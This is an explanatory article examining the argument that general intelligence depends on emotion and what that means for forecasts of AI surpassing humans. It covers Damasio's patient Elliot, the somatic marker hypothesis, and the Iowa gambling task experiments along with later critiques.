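# Emotional intelligence, general intelligence and forecasts of AI surpassing humans

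## The question and the argument behind it

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. General intelligence is the capacity to perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think that general intelligence depends on emotion, and that a machine that only reasons would therefore fall short of a human, however well it reasoned. If they are right, AI may surpass humans later than forecast, and some of what has been forecast may never happen.

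Definitions of general intelligence usually concern what a system can do. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris calls it "the ability to learn new concepts and employ them in unfamiliar contexts". *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines it as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. Neither definition mentions emotion, so anyone who thinks emotion is necessary has to show that a system without it would fail at tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Researchers differ on exactly what qualifies, which changes the dates they forecast, but this rough definition is enough to state the argument.

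### The argument in steps

The main evidence comes from Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They kept their measured intelligence but lost much of their emotion and managed their lives badly.

1. People who lose much of their emotion decide badly, although their reasoning is intact.
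2. So capable decision-making needs emotion.
3. AI systems lack emotion.
4. So AI systems will reach human level late, or never.

Steps 1 and 3 are factual claims about patients and machines respectively. Step 2 generalises from a small number of people with brain damage to every possible decision-maker. Step 4 follows only if we also assume that reaching human level requires good decisions as well as good answers to problems set by others, and that engineers cannot soon supply emotion or something else that serves the same function.

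Someone who says "late" thinks that engineers could build emotion into a machine but do not yet know how, while someone who says "never" thinks that emotion depends on something no machine can have, such as a living body.

### Who makes the argument

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, gave an unusually clear statement of it in a short essay, *Caring Machines*. Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers, published the essay in January 2015 among 186 answers to the question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*

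Marsh starts from Damasio's patient Elliot, whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) was massively injured after surgery for a tumour. He kept his long-term memory, vocabulary, and mathematical and spatial reasoning, all abilities that she points out computers can replicate. Yet he struggled to decide what to eat for lunch, when to see a doctor or which pen to write with. Marsh explains that a decision requires wanting one outcome more than another, and that "wanting is fundamentally emotional". As she describes it, deep brain structures such as the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens respond to signs that something good or bad may follow. They pass this information to the vmPFC, which mediates among the options. People choose between an apple and an orange by a vague feeling of wanting one more, not by a formula, and Elliot could no longer produce that feeling.

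She then compares him to people with severe depression who spend days in bed because they expect no pleasure from anything they might do. A machine that could think but not feel would be in the same state, "forever bedbound". Marsh accepts that thinking alone can solve problems, but she argues that solving problems is not the same as making decisions. She concludes that people have nothing to fear from thinking machines unless those machines can also feel. Others could easily turn this argument into a forecast, since a system indifferent to every option could hardly run a company or a household, however high its exam scores. She also thought it unlikely that anyone would reproduce feeling in a machine soon, because neuroscientists were so far from understanding how subjective experience arises. If someone did, she wanted the machine to be able to care about others as well, hence the essay's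 title.

Damasio made his own remarks in 2018, the year he published *The Strange Order of Things*, a book on feeling and the origins of culture. In *The Biological Origins Of Culture*, an interview for The WorldPost, Gardels asked him to explain his criticism of mainstream AI. Damasio answered that minds operate in two registers. The first covers perception, movement, memory, reasoning and language, including mathematics. He said this register has to be precise, is easy to describe in computational terms, and is captured well by AI and robotics. The second covers emotions and feelings, which describe the state of life in the body. He said it "does not lend itself easily to a computational account" and that AI and robotics at the time did not address it.

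This view rests on his theory of homeostasis, the regulation by which an organism meets its energy needs and keeps enough in reserve to survive stress. He thinks a creature senses through its feelings how well that regulation is going. He therefore holds that nervous systems make minds only in cooperation with the body's much older metabolic, endocrine, immune and circulatory systems. He said that people developed many of the tools of progress through reason and science, but that emotions and feelings largely prompted them to do so.

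Gardels, who interviewed Damasio, drew a stronger conclusion that is often attributed to Damasio himself. In an essay of 2 March 2018, *Human Intelligence Can't Be Transferred To Machines*, Gardels reasoned that if human intelligence is grounded in biology, then "by definition" nobody can transfer it to a machine. In the interview, Damasio spoke only about the AI of the time and the difficulty of a computational account. He and Kingson Man have proposed building artificial equivalents of homeostasis into machines so that the machines would have motives of their own, according to *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to give AI something like emotion. Shermer (2026) reports in *Why Consciousness Needs a Body* that in October 2026 Damasio allowed that machines might have a form of consciousness, though one fundamentally different from the human kind.

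The argument also appears in forecasts with specific dates. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no machine would have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. One reason Kapor gave in *Why I Think I Will Win* was that "Emotion is as or more basic than cognition". In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil agreed with that sentence but maintained that a machine would pass by 2029. O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, reported that Kurzweil still gave 2029 as the date for a working artificial brain and named emotional intelligence as the area where humans still had an edge.

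Kapor and Kurzweil shared a premise but bet against each other, partly because Kurzweil expected faster progress. They also had different things in mind when they wrote about emotion. Kapor wrote of feelings that "bound and shape the envelope of what is thinkable", which is a claim about how a mind works from the inside. Kurzweil wrote of the ability to perceive emotion and respond to it appropriately, which is a skill a machine might learn.

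### Three things "emotional intelligence" can mean

In arguments about AI the phrase covers at least three things, and each turns the four steps into a different argument.

Emotion can mean valuation, which is marking options as better or worse so that the decision-maker can choose one. Marsh uses this sense when she says that a decision requires wanting. *Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, a post on the web forum LessWrong by a writer called pjeby, extends the idea from choosing to thinking. Pjeby argues that logic can check ideas but cannot come up with them, that a thinker needs some notion of "useful" to come up with useful ideas, and that for humans this notion is emotional. One commenter objected that people with damage to the emotional centres of the brain get nothing done, yet tell truth from falsehood as well as before. If emotion means valuation, step 3 becomes the engineering question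 of whether AI systems have any working way to rank what they might do next. Not everyone accepts that they must lack one. Li and colleagues report that the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects autonomous machines to have equivalents of emotion as an inevitable part of their design.

Emotional intelligence can also mean skill at recognising other people's emotions, predicting them and responding well. This is closer to the ordinary use of the phrase and to much of what tests of emotional intelligence measure. Two other contributors to the Edge collection wrote about it. Kate Jeffery, a neuroscientist at University College London, argued that machines working among people will need to recognise emotions, and will need emotions of their own to react appropriately. Nick Enfield, a linguist at the University of Sydney, wrote that machines comply but do not cooperate, because cooperation requires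 shared goals and a shared stake in the outcome. An AI system that lacked this skill would fall short in nursing, negotiation or management but might still be excellent at mathematics. As Marsh tells it, Elliot had trouble with his own lunch and diary rather than with reading other people, so his case gives little support to this version of the argument.

It can also mean felt emotion, the conscious experience of emotion as distinct from its role in guiding behaviour. Marsh also relies on this sense when she describes wanting as a "visceral pang". In her answer to Edge, Noga Arikha, then at the Warburg Institute in London, wrote that machines would remain occasional analogies for thought until somebody replicated "the embodied emotional being", which she did not believe anyone could do. In this sense, step 3 becomes a claim about machine consciousness and is very hard to test. Li and colleagues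 say that science cannot verify even whether humans feel the emotions they express. They define their subject, artificial emotion, as emotion-like states that enter into a system's representations and decisions, and add that such states do not directly imply feeling.

Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, could rank positions on a board but could not read a face. A machine can also seem more emotionally capable while doing its task less well. In an experiment by Hamacher and co-workers, described by Li and colleagues, people found a robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion, although it took significantly longer to finish an assembly task than a neutral version did. So a language model's high score on a test of emotional understanding is no evidence that it can set priorities over a month of work. Likewise,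 proof that the model feels nothing, if anyone could provide it, would not show that it chooses badly.

### How strong a claim

People who say that intelligence needs emotion also differ in how much they claim. The mildest version is that emotion helps humans decide, either by speeding them up or by steering them away from options that have hurt them before. A stronger version is that human brains need emotion, so a person who loses it also loses good judgement, even if other abilities remain. The strongest version, the necessity claim, is that no system of any kind can be generally intelligent without emotion or emotional intelligence.

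Studies of patients can provide direct evidence about the two claims about humans. The necessity claim requires a further argument, because the human brain may need something only because of how it evolved. Human brains need sleep, for example, but that alone does not show whether a thinking machine would. Bakshi describes the difficulty as a sample of one, since humans are the only general intelligence available for study. He proposes counting a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fail across some non-trivial class of domains.

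A writer can accept that intelligence requires emotion in one sense of "emotion" and reject it in another. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, hold that any intelligent agent needs motivation and a way to tell good states from bad ones, which amounts to valuation. But they class affect and consciousness as properties of humans rather than of intelligence, and they allow that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, similarly argues that general intelligence appears to require an emotion-like architecture, and that current language models may have part of one without any accompanying experience. Li and colleagues think the need for emotion depends on the goal, so that narrow tools need none, while a highly autonomous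 AGI may need a controlled system of internal drives and evaluation. Marsh goes furthest by treating felt emotion as necessary, since she writes of any "entity" that cannot experience wanting.

These possibilities have very different implications for AGI forecasts. If emotion merely helps humans, the forecast date need not change. If human brains cannot do without it, this matters most to forecasters who expect AGI to come from copying the brain, since the copy would have to include the emotional parts. If no mind can do without it, AGI cannot arrive before machines have emotion in whichever sense the claim intends. Ma and Narayanan think the valuation part is already within reach, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, has produced programs that rank their options well enough to beat the best humans at chess and Go. Marsh's view in 2015 was that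 the wait would be long.

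## Somatic markers: Damasio's patients and the Iowa gambling task

Most people who argue that intelligence needs emotion cite the same patient, whom Damasio calls Elliot in his book and EVR in his research papers. He is the man in Marsh's essay who could not choose a lunch or a pen. He did well on every standard intelligence test while his life fell apart, and Damasio came to think that a loss of emotion was the best remaining explanation.

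### Elliot

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes Elliot before his illness as a good husband and father who worked at a business firm and had his colleagues' respect. Then Elliot developed severe headaches and trouble concentrating, and others had to finish or correct his work. He had a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes that cover the brain. It had grown to the size of a small orange just above his nasal cavities and was pressing both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), a review of research on such patients, gives his age at the operation as 35.

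Later scans showed damage to the parts of both frontal lobes above the eye sockets and along the midline. On the right, the damage also destroyed the white matter in the core of the lobe, which disabled much of the right frontal cortex. The rest of his brain was intact, including the areas for language and movement. Elliot had therefore lost more than his vmPFC, which is a common difficulty with such patients. Schneider and Koenigs point out that the vmPFC has no agreed borders and that patients whom researchers group together have injuries that only partly overlap.

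Elliot could still do most of the individual tasks his job required, but he could not keep them in order. He needed prompting to get started in the morning. If he had a client's documents to sort, he might stop and read one of them carefully for the rest of the day, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him, and so did later employers. He collected junk. He started businesses ranging from home-building to investment management. One venture, which he entered with a disreputable partner despite his friends' warnings, went bankrupt, and he lost all his savings. His wife divorced him, he married a woman of whom his family and friends disapproved, and that marriage soon ended. When Damasio met him, he was living in a sibling's care. His disability benefits had been stopped because several professionals had declared his mental faculties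 intact. The payments resumed after Damasio explained that the cause of his problems was neurological.

Damasio expected to find a hidden intellectual defect, since people with frontal damage often fail a few specialised tests even when their IQ is normal. Elliot's IQ was in the superior range. He scored 100 and 95 percent on two tests that required him to remember items while counting backward or doing calculations. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and must notice when the examiner changes the rule. People with frontal damage tend to stick to the old rule, but Elliot adjusted easily. He could also make sensible estimates from limited knowledge, such as how many giraffes there are in New York City. A standard personality inventory also showed nothing abnormal.

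It was still possible that he had forgotten how people ought to behave. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver therefore gave him five tasks about social life:

- suggest ways to keep a spouse from getting angry about a broken flower pot
- describe what might follow when a bank teller hands over too much money
- explain how a newcomer to a neighbourhood came to have good friends there
- choose the cartoon panel that shows what will probably happen next
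- say whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why.

Elliot did at least as well as healthy people on all of them. At the end of one session, after producing plenty of workable options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio concluded from this remark that Elliot's reasoning failed late, at or near the point of choice. Most of the tasks required Elliot to think of options or consequences, but not to choose. Nor did his answers change the situation and force him to think again, as they would in a real negotiation or marriage. Schneider and Koenigs describe later experiments that complicate this conclusion a little, in which groups of people with vmPFC damage also came up with fewer workable options than others when the problem was open-ended.

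Damasio took some time to consider emotion, because Elliot's charm, quiet humor and self-control did not look like symptoms. But Elliot described his own ruin as if he had merely watched it, and Damasio felt that he suffered more from hearing the story than Elliot did from telling it. In many hours of conversation, Damasio saw no sadness or impatience in him, even when he kept repeating the same questions. Then another colleague, Daniel Tranel, showed Elliot pictures of burning houses and people about to drown. Elliot volunteered that subjects that had once stirred strong emotion in him no longer caused any reaction, good or bad. Damasio described his condition as "to know but not to feel".

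### Other patients, and Phineas Gage

By 1994, Damasio and his colleagues had studied twelve patients with similar damage, all of whom combined poor decisions with flat emotion. This was stronger evidence for a theory of human reason than a single man with an unusually large injury. Damasio also found older cases, including a New York stockbroker whom the neurologist Brickner described in 1932. After an operation on a frontal tumour, the man could still calculate and play a good game of checkers, but he never carried out even the simplest of his plans for returning to work.

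The emotional loss in these patients is partial. Schneider and Koenigs cite work by Barrash and co-workers, who found blunted emotion in a larger group of patients, but also irritability and a low tolerance for frustration. Later experiments on the patients' bodily responses gave a better idea of what they had lost.

Damasio presents Elliot as a modern counterpart of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron rod through his head. In the usual account, Gage kept his intellect but became unreliable and foul-mouthed, and could not hold a job. In 1994 Hanna Damasio and her colleagues reconstructed the rod's path through the skull and concluded that the damage centred on the vmPFC. Much less is known about his behaviour. Malcolm Macmillan, who has studied the case records for years, stresses that only a couple of hundred words of testimony describe how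 Gage changed. In *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) refer readers to Macmillan's critique of Damasio's account. Damasio himself concedes that the record does not establish whether Gage had Elliot's emotional defect. Gage's case therefore adds very little to the evidence about emotion.

### How a somatic marker works

Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain these patients. A somatic marker is a bodily signal, or the brain's simulation of one, that tags an option as good or bad. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) describes how he thinks such signals arise and what they do. Suppose a charming man with a poor reputation invites a woman to go into business with him, and she once lost money to someone similar.

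1. When she lost the money, her vmPFC recorded a link between that kind of situation and the bad emotional state that came with it. It stores only the link. Other parts of the brain hold the facts, and the emotional state needs no permanent storage because the body can produce it again.
2. Now she considers the new offer. She imagines signing, and what may follow immediately and in the long run.
3. These images activate the link in the vmPFC, which triggers an emotional response through structures such as the amygdala. In what Damasio calls the "body loop", her heart, gut and muscles actually change, and the brain registers the change. In the "as if body loop", signals bypass the body and go straight to the somatosensory cortices, the regions that map it. Those regions then adopt the pattern that a real bodily change would have produced.
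4. The bodily pattern is present in her brain at the same time as the image of signing, and so marks that option as bad. She may notice this as a sinking feeling. She may also notice nothing and just find herself less inclined to sign.
5. She drops the option, or at least needs a good reason to keep it, and weighs the costs and benefits of whatever remains.

A marker narrows a decision enough for a person to reason about it. Damasio still expects people to use logic to make the final choice, but comparing every option and possible outcome logically takes too long when there are many of both and the outcomes are uncertain. He thinks markers also strengthen attention and working memory, so that a person can keep the relevant outcomes in mind.

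Damasio argues that the body plays a part in decisions such as choosing a business partner because social and personal situations often end in reward or punishment, and so in pleasure or pain, which the brain represents as states of the body. He suspects that a mechanism for choosing good responses over bad ones evolved first for basic survival, and that humans now use it for more abstract problems too. The vmPFC is well placed to connect social and personal situations with bodily states because it receives information from all the senses, has two-way connections with the amygdala and the hippocampus, and sends signals to the centres that control the heart and other organs.

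The marking in step 4 is a form of valuation, since it ranks an option as better or worse. Damasio writes that many daily decisions undoubtedly proceed without feelings, because the bodily state, or its substitute, can influence a choice without reaching consciousness. His theory therefore gives less support than one might expect to Marsh's view that a decision requires a conscious pang of wanting. He also thinks people may now use the as-if loop more often than the body loop. If so, many decisions involve the brain's imitation of a bodily change rather than a real one.

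### What should happen when the vmPFC is damaged

If the vmPFC holds the links between situations and emotional states, then losing it should remove the emotional tagging but leave factual knowledge and logic intact. Damasio writes that options and outcomes then "become virtually equalized", so the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and may ignore past experience. He expects this to do little harm in situations where the person's past experience involved little emotion, but to be disastrous where it involved a lot. That would explain how Elliot could do well on intelligence tests but badly in business and marriage.

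Damasio also attributes random and impulsive choices to the same loss. Elliot seemed both indecisive and impulsive, since he could spend an afternoon on a filing system and also put all his savings into a bad venture. But a theory that allows for both is hard to refute with stories about patients, especially when Damasio devised it to explain those patients. Its predictions about the body are easier to test.

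One of them concerns the difference between simple and learned emotional triggers. Damasio thinks a sudden loud noise can set off a bodily response by a route that bypasses the cortex. A picture of a disaster upsets only someone who understands what it means, and he thinks that response depends on the vmPFC. People with vmPFC damage should therefore react normally to the noise but not to the picture.

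Damasio and his colleagues tested this by measuring skin conductance responses, brief changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, caused by sweating. They compared healthy people, people with brain damage outside the frontal lobes, and people with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain who had made bad decisions since the injury. All three groups responded normally to loud noises and to taking a deep breath. The healthy people and those with damage elsewhere also responded to pictures of mutilated bodies and social catastrophes, but hardly at all to landscapes and abstract patterns. The people with vmPFC damage did not respond to the disturbing pictures. Their sweat glands and basic reflexes worked, so they must have had trouble producing a bodily response to the meaning of what they saw.

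Schneider and Koenigs report that vmPFC damage makes preferences less consistent, so that a patient who prefers X to Y and Y to Z may not choose X over Z. It also disrupts simple preferences between foods, colours or famous people. In one experiment, patients kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of, unlike the comparison groups. These results fit the idea that people with vmPFC damage no longer value options properly, but they do not show that the value normally arrives as a signal from the body, which is the more distinctive part of Damasio's theory.

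### The Iowa gambling task

Elliot's problem was obvious to anyone who knew him, yet for years no laboratory test could detect it. At the University of Iowa, where Damasio was then working, Antoine Bechara led the development of a card game that could. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes the game. A player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much profit as possible from four decks that look the same. The player turns over one card at a time and may switch decks at any point. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player does not know this in advance.

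Decks A and B look better at first because they pay $100 a card, while decks C and D pay only $50, but A and B also carry much larger penalties. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) reproduces the original schedule, which begins as follows.

| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Total won | Total penalties | Net result | Average per card |
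|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150 (card 3), $300 (card 5), $200 (card 7), $250 (card 9), $350 (card 10) | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 (card 9) | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | $50 on each of cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | $500 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | $250 (card 10) | $500 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |

Ten cards from deck A win $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, an average loss of $25 a card. Deck B has the same average loss, but its whole penalty falls on one card in the ten. Ten cards from deck C or D win $500 and cost $250, an average gain of $25 a card. In later sets of ten, the penalties fall on different cards, and those in deck C vary between $25 and $75, but the totals stay the same.

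Based on these averages, a player who draws *g* cards from the good decks and *b* cards from the bad ones can expect to finish with a profit of about $25 × (*g* − *b*). Drawing 70 good cards and 30 bad ones would give a gain of about $1,000, the reverse would give a loss of the same size, and equal numbers would break even.

The bad decks look good at first. The first eight cards of deck B pay $800 with no penalties, twice as much as the first eight of deck D, but deck B's ninth card carries a $1,250 penalty. The Iowa researchers asked healthy volunteers with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and track the penalties, but none could give each deck's net gain or loss. So players have to form a rough impression of which decks are risky, just as people have to judge a job or a business partner without exact figures.

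### The first experiment, 1994

In 1994, Bechara and colleagues gave the task to EVR, to six other people with vmPFC damage and similar problems in daily life, and to 44 healthy people. They also tested nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had memory defects.

The healthy players tried all four decks and at first returned often to A and B. They gradually moved to C and D and returned to the bad decks only occasionally. EVR started the same way and also drew several cards from C and D, but then went back to A and B more and more regularly. The other six behaved like him. Overall, the people with vmPFC damage drew more cards from the bad decks than the good ones, while the healthy players did the opposite. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The nine people with damage elsewhere did about as well as the healthy players,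 so brain damage in general did not explain the difference.

EVR did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and once more after six months. Healthy players who repeated the game improved.

The researchers tested whether the patients simply found large wins irresistible or were indifferent to losses, using a version of the game in which the penalties came at once and the rewards came later. Patients who found rewards irresistible should have chosen the decks with the larger delayed rewards, and patients indifferent to losses should have ignored the immediate penalties. Instead, the immediate penalties influenced them more than the delayed rewards did. In the original game, too, they avoided a deck for a while after a heavy loss, as healthy players did, but returned to it sooner. The researchers concluded that the patients paid too little attention to future consequences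 of any kind, and called this "myopia for the future". In later work described by Dunn and colleagues, the Iowa team made the delayed results of the bad decks even worse, and people with vmPFC damage still played badly.

This experiment showed that the task could detect the patients' problem. It could not show how common the problem is after vmPFC damage, because the researchers had chosen people who already made bad decisions in daily life. It also did not measure emotion. Bechara and colleagues suggested that the patients might lack somatic markers for future outcomes, or might be unable to keep those outcomes in mind long enough to reason about them. The second explanation would be a problem with working memory, not emotion. The researchers therefore went on to measure players' bodily responses during the game.

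### Sweating before a bad choice, 1996

In 1996 the Iowa team published a study of 12 healthy people and seven people with frontal damage that included the vmPFC. The team recorded skin conductance throughout the game. Dunn and colleagues explain that this required a longer pause between cards, typically more than 15 seconds, so that skin conductance could return to normal before the next choice.

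Both groups sweated slightly after they won or lost money. After some experience of the game, the healthy players also began to sweat in the few seconds before they chose a card, which the patients never did. These anticipatory responses were larger before a choice from A or B than before one from C or D, and they grew as the game went on.

Together with the picture experiment, this gives a more exact idea of what the patients had lost. They could react to a loud noise or to having just lost money, but they lacked a bodily reaction to the thought of a loss that might be coming, the kind of signal Damasio had proposed. A person who reacts to a loss only after it happens will leave a bad deck for a while and then come back to it, as EVR did.

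However, it was still unclear whether the sweating steered healthy players away from the bad decks, or whether they first worked out that A and B were risky and then sweated because they were nervous about reaching for them. Damasio thought the second explanation less plausible, partly because of his views on how markers evolved. He also mentioned newer work in his laboratory in which the responses began long before players had any idea which decks were bad.

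### Knowing which decks are bad, 1997

That newer work became the best-known experiment on the theory. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues measured skin conductance while ten healthy people and six people with vmPFC damage played the game. This time they also interrupted the players about every ten cards to ask what they understood about the game.

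The answers fell into four periods. At first, players had not met a penalty. They then met penalties but had no idea what was going on, a "pre-hunch" period that began on average around card 10. Around card 50, they began to suspect that some decks were worse than others. In the "conceptual" period, which started around card 80, they could say with confidence which decks were good and bad. These averages and descriptions come from *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, a reply to critics by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005).

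During the pre-hunch period, the healthy players began to sweat before risky choices and to prefer the good decks, though by their own account they did not yet know which decks were good. About three of the ten never reached the conceptual period, but they still sweated before risky choices and chose well. The researchers inferred that an unconscious signal had started to guide the players before they understood the game. Critics have since argued that the players knew more than the researchers thought.

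The patients' results matter more for the question of whether reasoning is enough. Three of the six reached the conceptual period and could tell the researchers which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from those decks and still showed no anticipatory responses. Bechara and colleagues wrote in their 1997 paper that without such signals "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

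This is strong evidence for Damasio's side, because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for these three people's losses, that they had failed to work out the game. They had reached the right conclusion and did not act on it, much as Elliot could list good options for a social problem and still not know what to do. The dispute about the healthy players does not undermine this finding. Bechara and colleagues stress in their reply that the theory depends on whether an emotional signal is present, not on whether players consciously understand the game. Even if healthy players knew much more than they had first admitted, that would not explain why patients with the same knowledge chose badly.

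Three patients are a very small sample, though. The same injury may also have separately damaged their ability to produce anticipatory sweating and their ability to act on what they knew, so the missing responses may not have caused the bad choices. To show that the bodily signal itself improves decisions, researchers would need to change the signal in people with an intact vmPFC and see whether they then chose differently, which none of the three experiments did.

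## How well the somatic-marker evidence has held up

The Iowa experiments did not establish whether a healthy player's sweating influences the choice of a card or merely accompanies it. In the early 2000s, other laboratories investigated this question and re-examined the Iowa team's conclusion that players start making good choices before they know why. Most of the results counted against Damasio's theory, some much more than others.

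### What players know about the decks

The original 1997 finding was statistically weak. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, point out that the healthy players' early preference for the good decks was not statistically significant. According to Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, the difference in sweating before good and bad choices was not significant either.

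Maia and McClelland also suspected that the Iowa team had asked the wrong questions. The team had invited players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. A player might not think to mention something, or might keep quiet about an idea that still seemed tentative. So Maia and McClelland randomly assigned 40 undergraduates to two groups of 20. One group answered the original questions. The other filled in a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and again after every ten. It asked players to rate each deck, to name the one deck they would keep if they could have only one, and to estimate each deck's average result. It then asked how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how big the average loss was. From those last three answers the researchers calculated what the player ought to expect:

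expected result per card = win per card − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who had learned deck B perfectly would answer that every card pays $100 and one in ten also carries a $1,250 loss, which works out to an average loss of $25 a card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250).

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far. They did this because decks A and B are ahead for the first few cards, so a player who favours them at that point is not making a mistake.

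Every time the researchers asked, even after only 20 cards, most players could identify one of the best decks on every measure. Players identified good decks more reliably than they chose them. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also say which decks were better. The exceptions were one player who picked at random for most of the game and a couple of early cases, when players were still trying out the decks. Only one other player ever favoured the right deck in both play and ratings without giving figures to support it, and she could explain her preference in words.

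The students who got the original questions reproduced the Iowa team's pattern, and the two groups played about equally well. The better questions had apparently brought out knowledge that the old ones missed. Maia and McClelland acknowledged that they had not shown that players acted on this knowledge, and that an unconscious signal might still play some part. But they argued that how healthy people play the game can be explained without such a signal.

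Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that awareness was irrelevant, and that the theory had never depended on the card game, because Damasio had based it on patients like Elliot. They also asked why, if players sweat because they know a deck is bad, patients who know this do not sweat. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the injury might cut the connections from knowledge to both action and the sweat glands. Neither side had an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

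Dunn and colleagues regard the Iowa reply as a retreat, since the same laboratory had earlier emphasised signals that work without awareness. A theory that no longer depends on whether players are aware is harder to refute, but it is also harder to distinguish from other accounts of how people learn the game. They accept that Damasio could still argue that some players may know only that a deck is "bad", without any grasp of the numbers, and that this label could itself be emotional.

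The Iowa team also argued that the sweating begins before even the knowledge Maia and McClelland had found. Maia and McClelland could not answer this because they had not measured skin conductance. Fernie and Tunney repeated their experiment and measured it, using 32 people, mostly postgraduate students, who played for real money. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, or after just over 20 if their answers are scored generously. Before that point, their anticipatory skin conductance responses did not differ between good and bad decks. The 27 players who showed knowledge began to favour the good decks only once they had it, and the other five stayed close to chance.

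Fernie and Tunney warn that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, especially in a small sample. One of their results also somewhat supports Damasio. Players who later showed knowledge of the game sweated more after losses on the bad decks than after losses on the good ones before they understood it, which could be an early stage in forming a marker.

A later analysis of the 2004 data raises problems for both sides. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) counted how many of the 100 cards the students took from each deck.

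| Deck | Long-run result | Cards taken, original questions | Cards taken, detailed questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | loss | 14.40 | 14.50 |
| B | loss | 27.00 | 21.95 |
| C | gain | 30.65 | 30.95 |
| D | gain | 27.95 | 32.60 |

Healthy students avoided deck A but not deck B, which loses the same amount on average but wins on nine cards in ten. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players follow how often a deck pays rather than its long-run return, and that neither hidden emotion nor conscious knowledge made these students farsighted. This result is common. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites a review in which participants chose deck B as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies. Dunn and colleagues report that around 20% of normal adults take more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones. These adults presumably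 don't ruin their lives as Elliot did, so bad play in this game is a poor guide to bad judgement outside it.

### Reversing a first impression

None of this explains why people with vmPFC damage play worse than others. Maia and McClelland proposed that these patients have trouble abandoning a learned preference. The bad decks pay well at first, so a player who can't abandon an early preference for them will keep choosing them.

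Some earlier evidence supported this. In 1994 Rolls and co-workers gave patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes a task in which touching one pattern on a screen won a point and touching another lost one. Once the patients had learned which was which, the researchers swapped them. The patients could report that the rule had changed, but they did not change their behaviour. Bechara's team objected that these injuries extended further to the side than those of the Iowa patients. Fellows and Farah then found the same problem in people whose damage was confined to the vmPFC. These patients learned the first rule normally and had trouble only with the reversal. In both studies, the patients who were worse at reversing also had more difficulty in daily life.

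In 2005 Fellows and Farah tested the idea on the card game. They kept the same cards in each deck but changed their order, so that decks A and B no longer had an early advantage. Dunn and colleagues report that people with vmPFC damage did as well as healthy players on this version.

This result is hard for Damasio to explain. Decks A and B still lost $25 a card on average, and the penalties were as large as before, so someone who lacked a bodily warning about risky decks should have struggled in either version. Instead, the patients did badly only when they first had to learn that A and B were good and then unlearn it. That also fits how EVR played, since he left a bad deck after a heavy loss but soon returned to it.

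Bechara and colleagues defended their theory in three ways. They argued that reversing a habit requires an emotional "stop" signal, so they would expect patients with vmPFC damage to have trouble with it. They noted that many of these patients, including Elliot, do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the rule keeps changing. They also asked why patients who understood the game still chose badly, if all they lacked was the ability to learn a reversal.

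The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because Rolls's patients also knew the rule had changed and still carried on as before. Calling the stop signal emotional supports the theory only if there is independent evidence that it is. Dunn and colleagues cite work by Izquierdo suggesting that reversal does not need the amygdala, although the amygdala is only one structure involved in emotion. The card-sorting results are a better defence. They show that at least some patients can abandon a rule when the examiner tells them plainly that they are wrong, so any problem with reversal must be narrower than a general inability to change strategy. A reversal problem also seems unlikely to explain everything about Elliot, who could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort papers by date or by size, when he had no old preference to overcome.

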